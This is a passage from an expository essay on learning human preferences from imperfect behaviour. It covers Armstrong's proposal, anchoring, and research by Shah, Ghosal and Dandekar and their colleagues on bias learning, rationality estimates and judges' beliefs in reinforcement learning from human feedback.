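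Infante and colleagues discuss a cafeteria customer who takes the cake if it is displayed prominently and the fruit if it is not. They imagine giving him all the powers in Sunstein and Thaler's definition of preferences, including complete information and perfect self-control. He can now reason flawlessly about calories and prices, but he may still feel more drawn to the cake when it is at the front. He cannot conclude by reasoning alone that the cake's position must not affect how much he wants it. So even without errors of reasoning, he may not have a single preference between cake and fruit.

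The anchoring experiment gives the critique some support if Ariely and colleagues are right that the students had only a range of prices in mind. The first planner-reward pair produces the student's bids only with an exact value of $30. But onlookers can't work out that value just by judging that the digits distorted her bid, and those who agree on this might still disagree about what she would otherwise have paid.

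Economists can partly answer this critique by pointing out that an error sometimes does conceal a stable preference. A man who misread a menu did want the fish, and he will say so when the wrong dish arrives. But for each supposed error, someone still needs a reason to think that the person had a definite preference.

The critique is a bigger problem for the modest reading of Armstrong's proposal than for the bold one. The modest reading treats verdicts as evidence of what a person wants, but if there is no inner agent, there is sometimes nothing for them to be evidence of. On the bold reading, verdicts help to define what the person wants, so Armstrong can admit that the person starts with conflicting and incomplete proto-preferences, and treat the reward function as something he constructs from them. He then has to defend his method of construction, because another method would produce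 different wants from the same proto-preferences.

### Attempts to learn wants from fallible people

Researchers who build machines that learn from people have had to make assumptions to get any result. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) asked whether a program could learn from data how a person plans, instead of having that built in. They give the example of a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A researcher who assumes noisy rationality cannot tell whether he underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

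The researchers assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They recognised that this is not enough, because someone who always pursues the opposite of what she wants also plans consistently. They therefore tried two further assumptions separately. In one version, they told the program what the person wanted in some of the tasks. In the other, the program began with a nearly perfect planner and adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

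They tested both on simulated people moving around small grids, where some squares were worth reaching and others worth avoiding. Some of these people chose perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or were too confident or too cautious, with or without random errors. The table shows what share of the best possible score a perfect planner could get for them using the wants the program had inferred.

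| What the program assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| People always choose best | 67.0% |
| People choose better options more often | 79.7% |
| Planner learned, with some wants known | 89.5% |
| Planner learned, starting near perfect | 85.0–86.4% |
| Planner learned, without that starting point | −3.9–2.6% |

The last row shows that without an assumption about competence, the program did about as well as if it had learned nothing, even though it had the same behaviour to learn from. The version that knew some wants had a lot of help, since it was given them for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples.

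Shah and colleagues call their results mixed because the neural network they used to imitate planning was inaccurate. When the simulated people chose perfectly, an exact planner scored 98.1 per cent and the learned planners scored about 87 per cent. But the exact planner averaged only 71.9 per cent over all the simulated people, so its advantage did not extend to every kind of person. The experiment included no real people. Their biases may vary more from task to task than the method allows.

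*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) kept noisy rationality but estimated each person's sensitivity *β*, which measures how reliably they choose. The researchers gave people a goal, watched how well they pursued it, and used that *β* to infer what the same people wanted in other tasks.

They found that it is worse to overestimate *β* than to underestimate it. Suppose a woman makes a choice that is 1 unit worse than her best option. An observer who assumes a sensitivity of *β* would give that choice a probability of at most e<sup>−*β*</sup>, given her true wants. This is 0.37 if *β* is 1 but only 0.007 if *β* is 5. An observer who overestimates *β* will therefore take one mistake as strong evidence against the correct account of what she wants.

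Estimating *β* also helped when simulated people were short-sighted or gave too much weight to the most intense moments of an experience. It did not help when they were too optimistic about what would happen. For some strengths of optimism, no combination of wants and noise came close to describing their behaviour. In a small study of seven real people, estimating *β* improved inferences from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons between two options, which people found easy.

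Ghosal and colleagues admit that their method assumes they can get a person to adopt a goal. It also assumes that she pursues her own goals about as reliably as the ones researchers give her. These assumptions rule out the reversed account of her, but only because the researchers assume she wants what they asked her to want.

Another problem with learning from people's verdicts on someone else's behaviour is that the verdicts depend on what the judges believe about that person or machine. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, study this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a machine on people's choices between samples of its behaviour. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long, safe one. A judge who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and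 a judge who doubts its skill will prefer the long one, although both want it to arrive quickly and safely. A program that assumes every judge expects perfect driving might infer that the second judge likes long drives.

In a simpler version, a safe option scores 0, and a risky one leads to a further choice, where the machine scores 10 if it chooses well and −10 if it chooses badly. If it chooses badly 30 per cent of the time, the risky option is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the judge should prefer it. At 60 per cent, the risky option is worth −2, so she should prefer the safe one. In a study with real people, Dandekar and colleagues changed participants' preferences by changing their beliefs about the machine's abilities.

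They also prove a limit on the harm from a wrong belief. If a judge misjudges one action's value by *δ*, the trained machine's expected total score falls by at most *δ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With *δ* = 1 and *γ* = 0.9, the loss is at most 10. The proof assumes that judges choose without random error and that the machine follows every preference they state. It also assumes that the judges' choices come from a true reward function and a belief about skill, a separation that Armstrong and Mindermann say cannot be inferred from behaviour.

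Language models could supply people's assumptions about one another more directly, because they learn from text in which people constantly explain what others wanted and where they went wrong. Armstrong has suggested that a machine with a good grasp of human concepts might need only a short instruction, such as to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. Liu and colleagues found partly encouraging results: the models they tested inferred preferences from choices much as people do, but overestimated how rational people are.

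A helper who relied on a language model in this way would assume that what people write about one another matches how they judge one another, and that training has not altered the pattern. He would also inherit the views of whoever wrote most on the subject. If he asked about the student's $50 bid, the answer would presumably be that it was anchoring, because psychologists and economists call it that. He would learn what specialists think about irrelevant numbers, but not whether most people agree or whether the student wanted the keyboard at that price.
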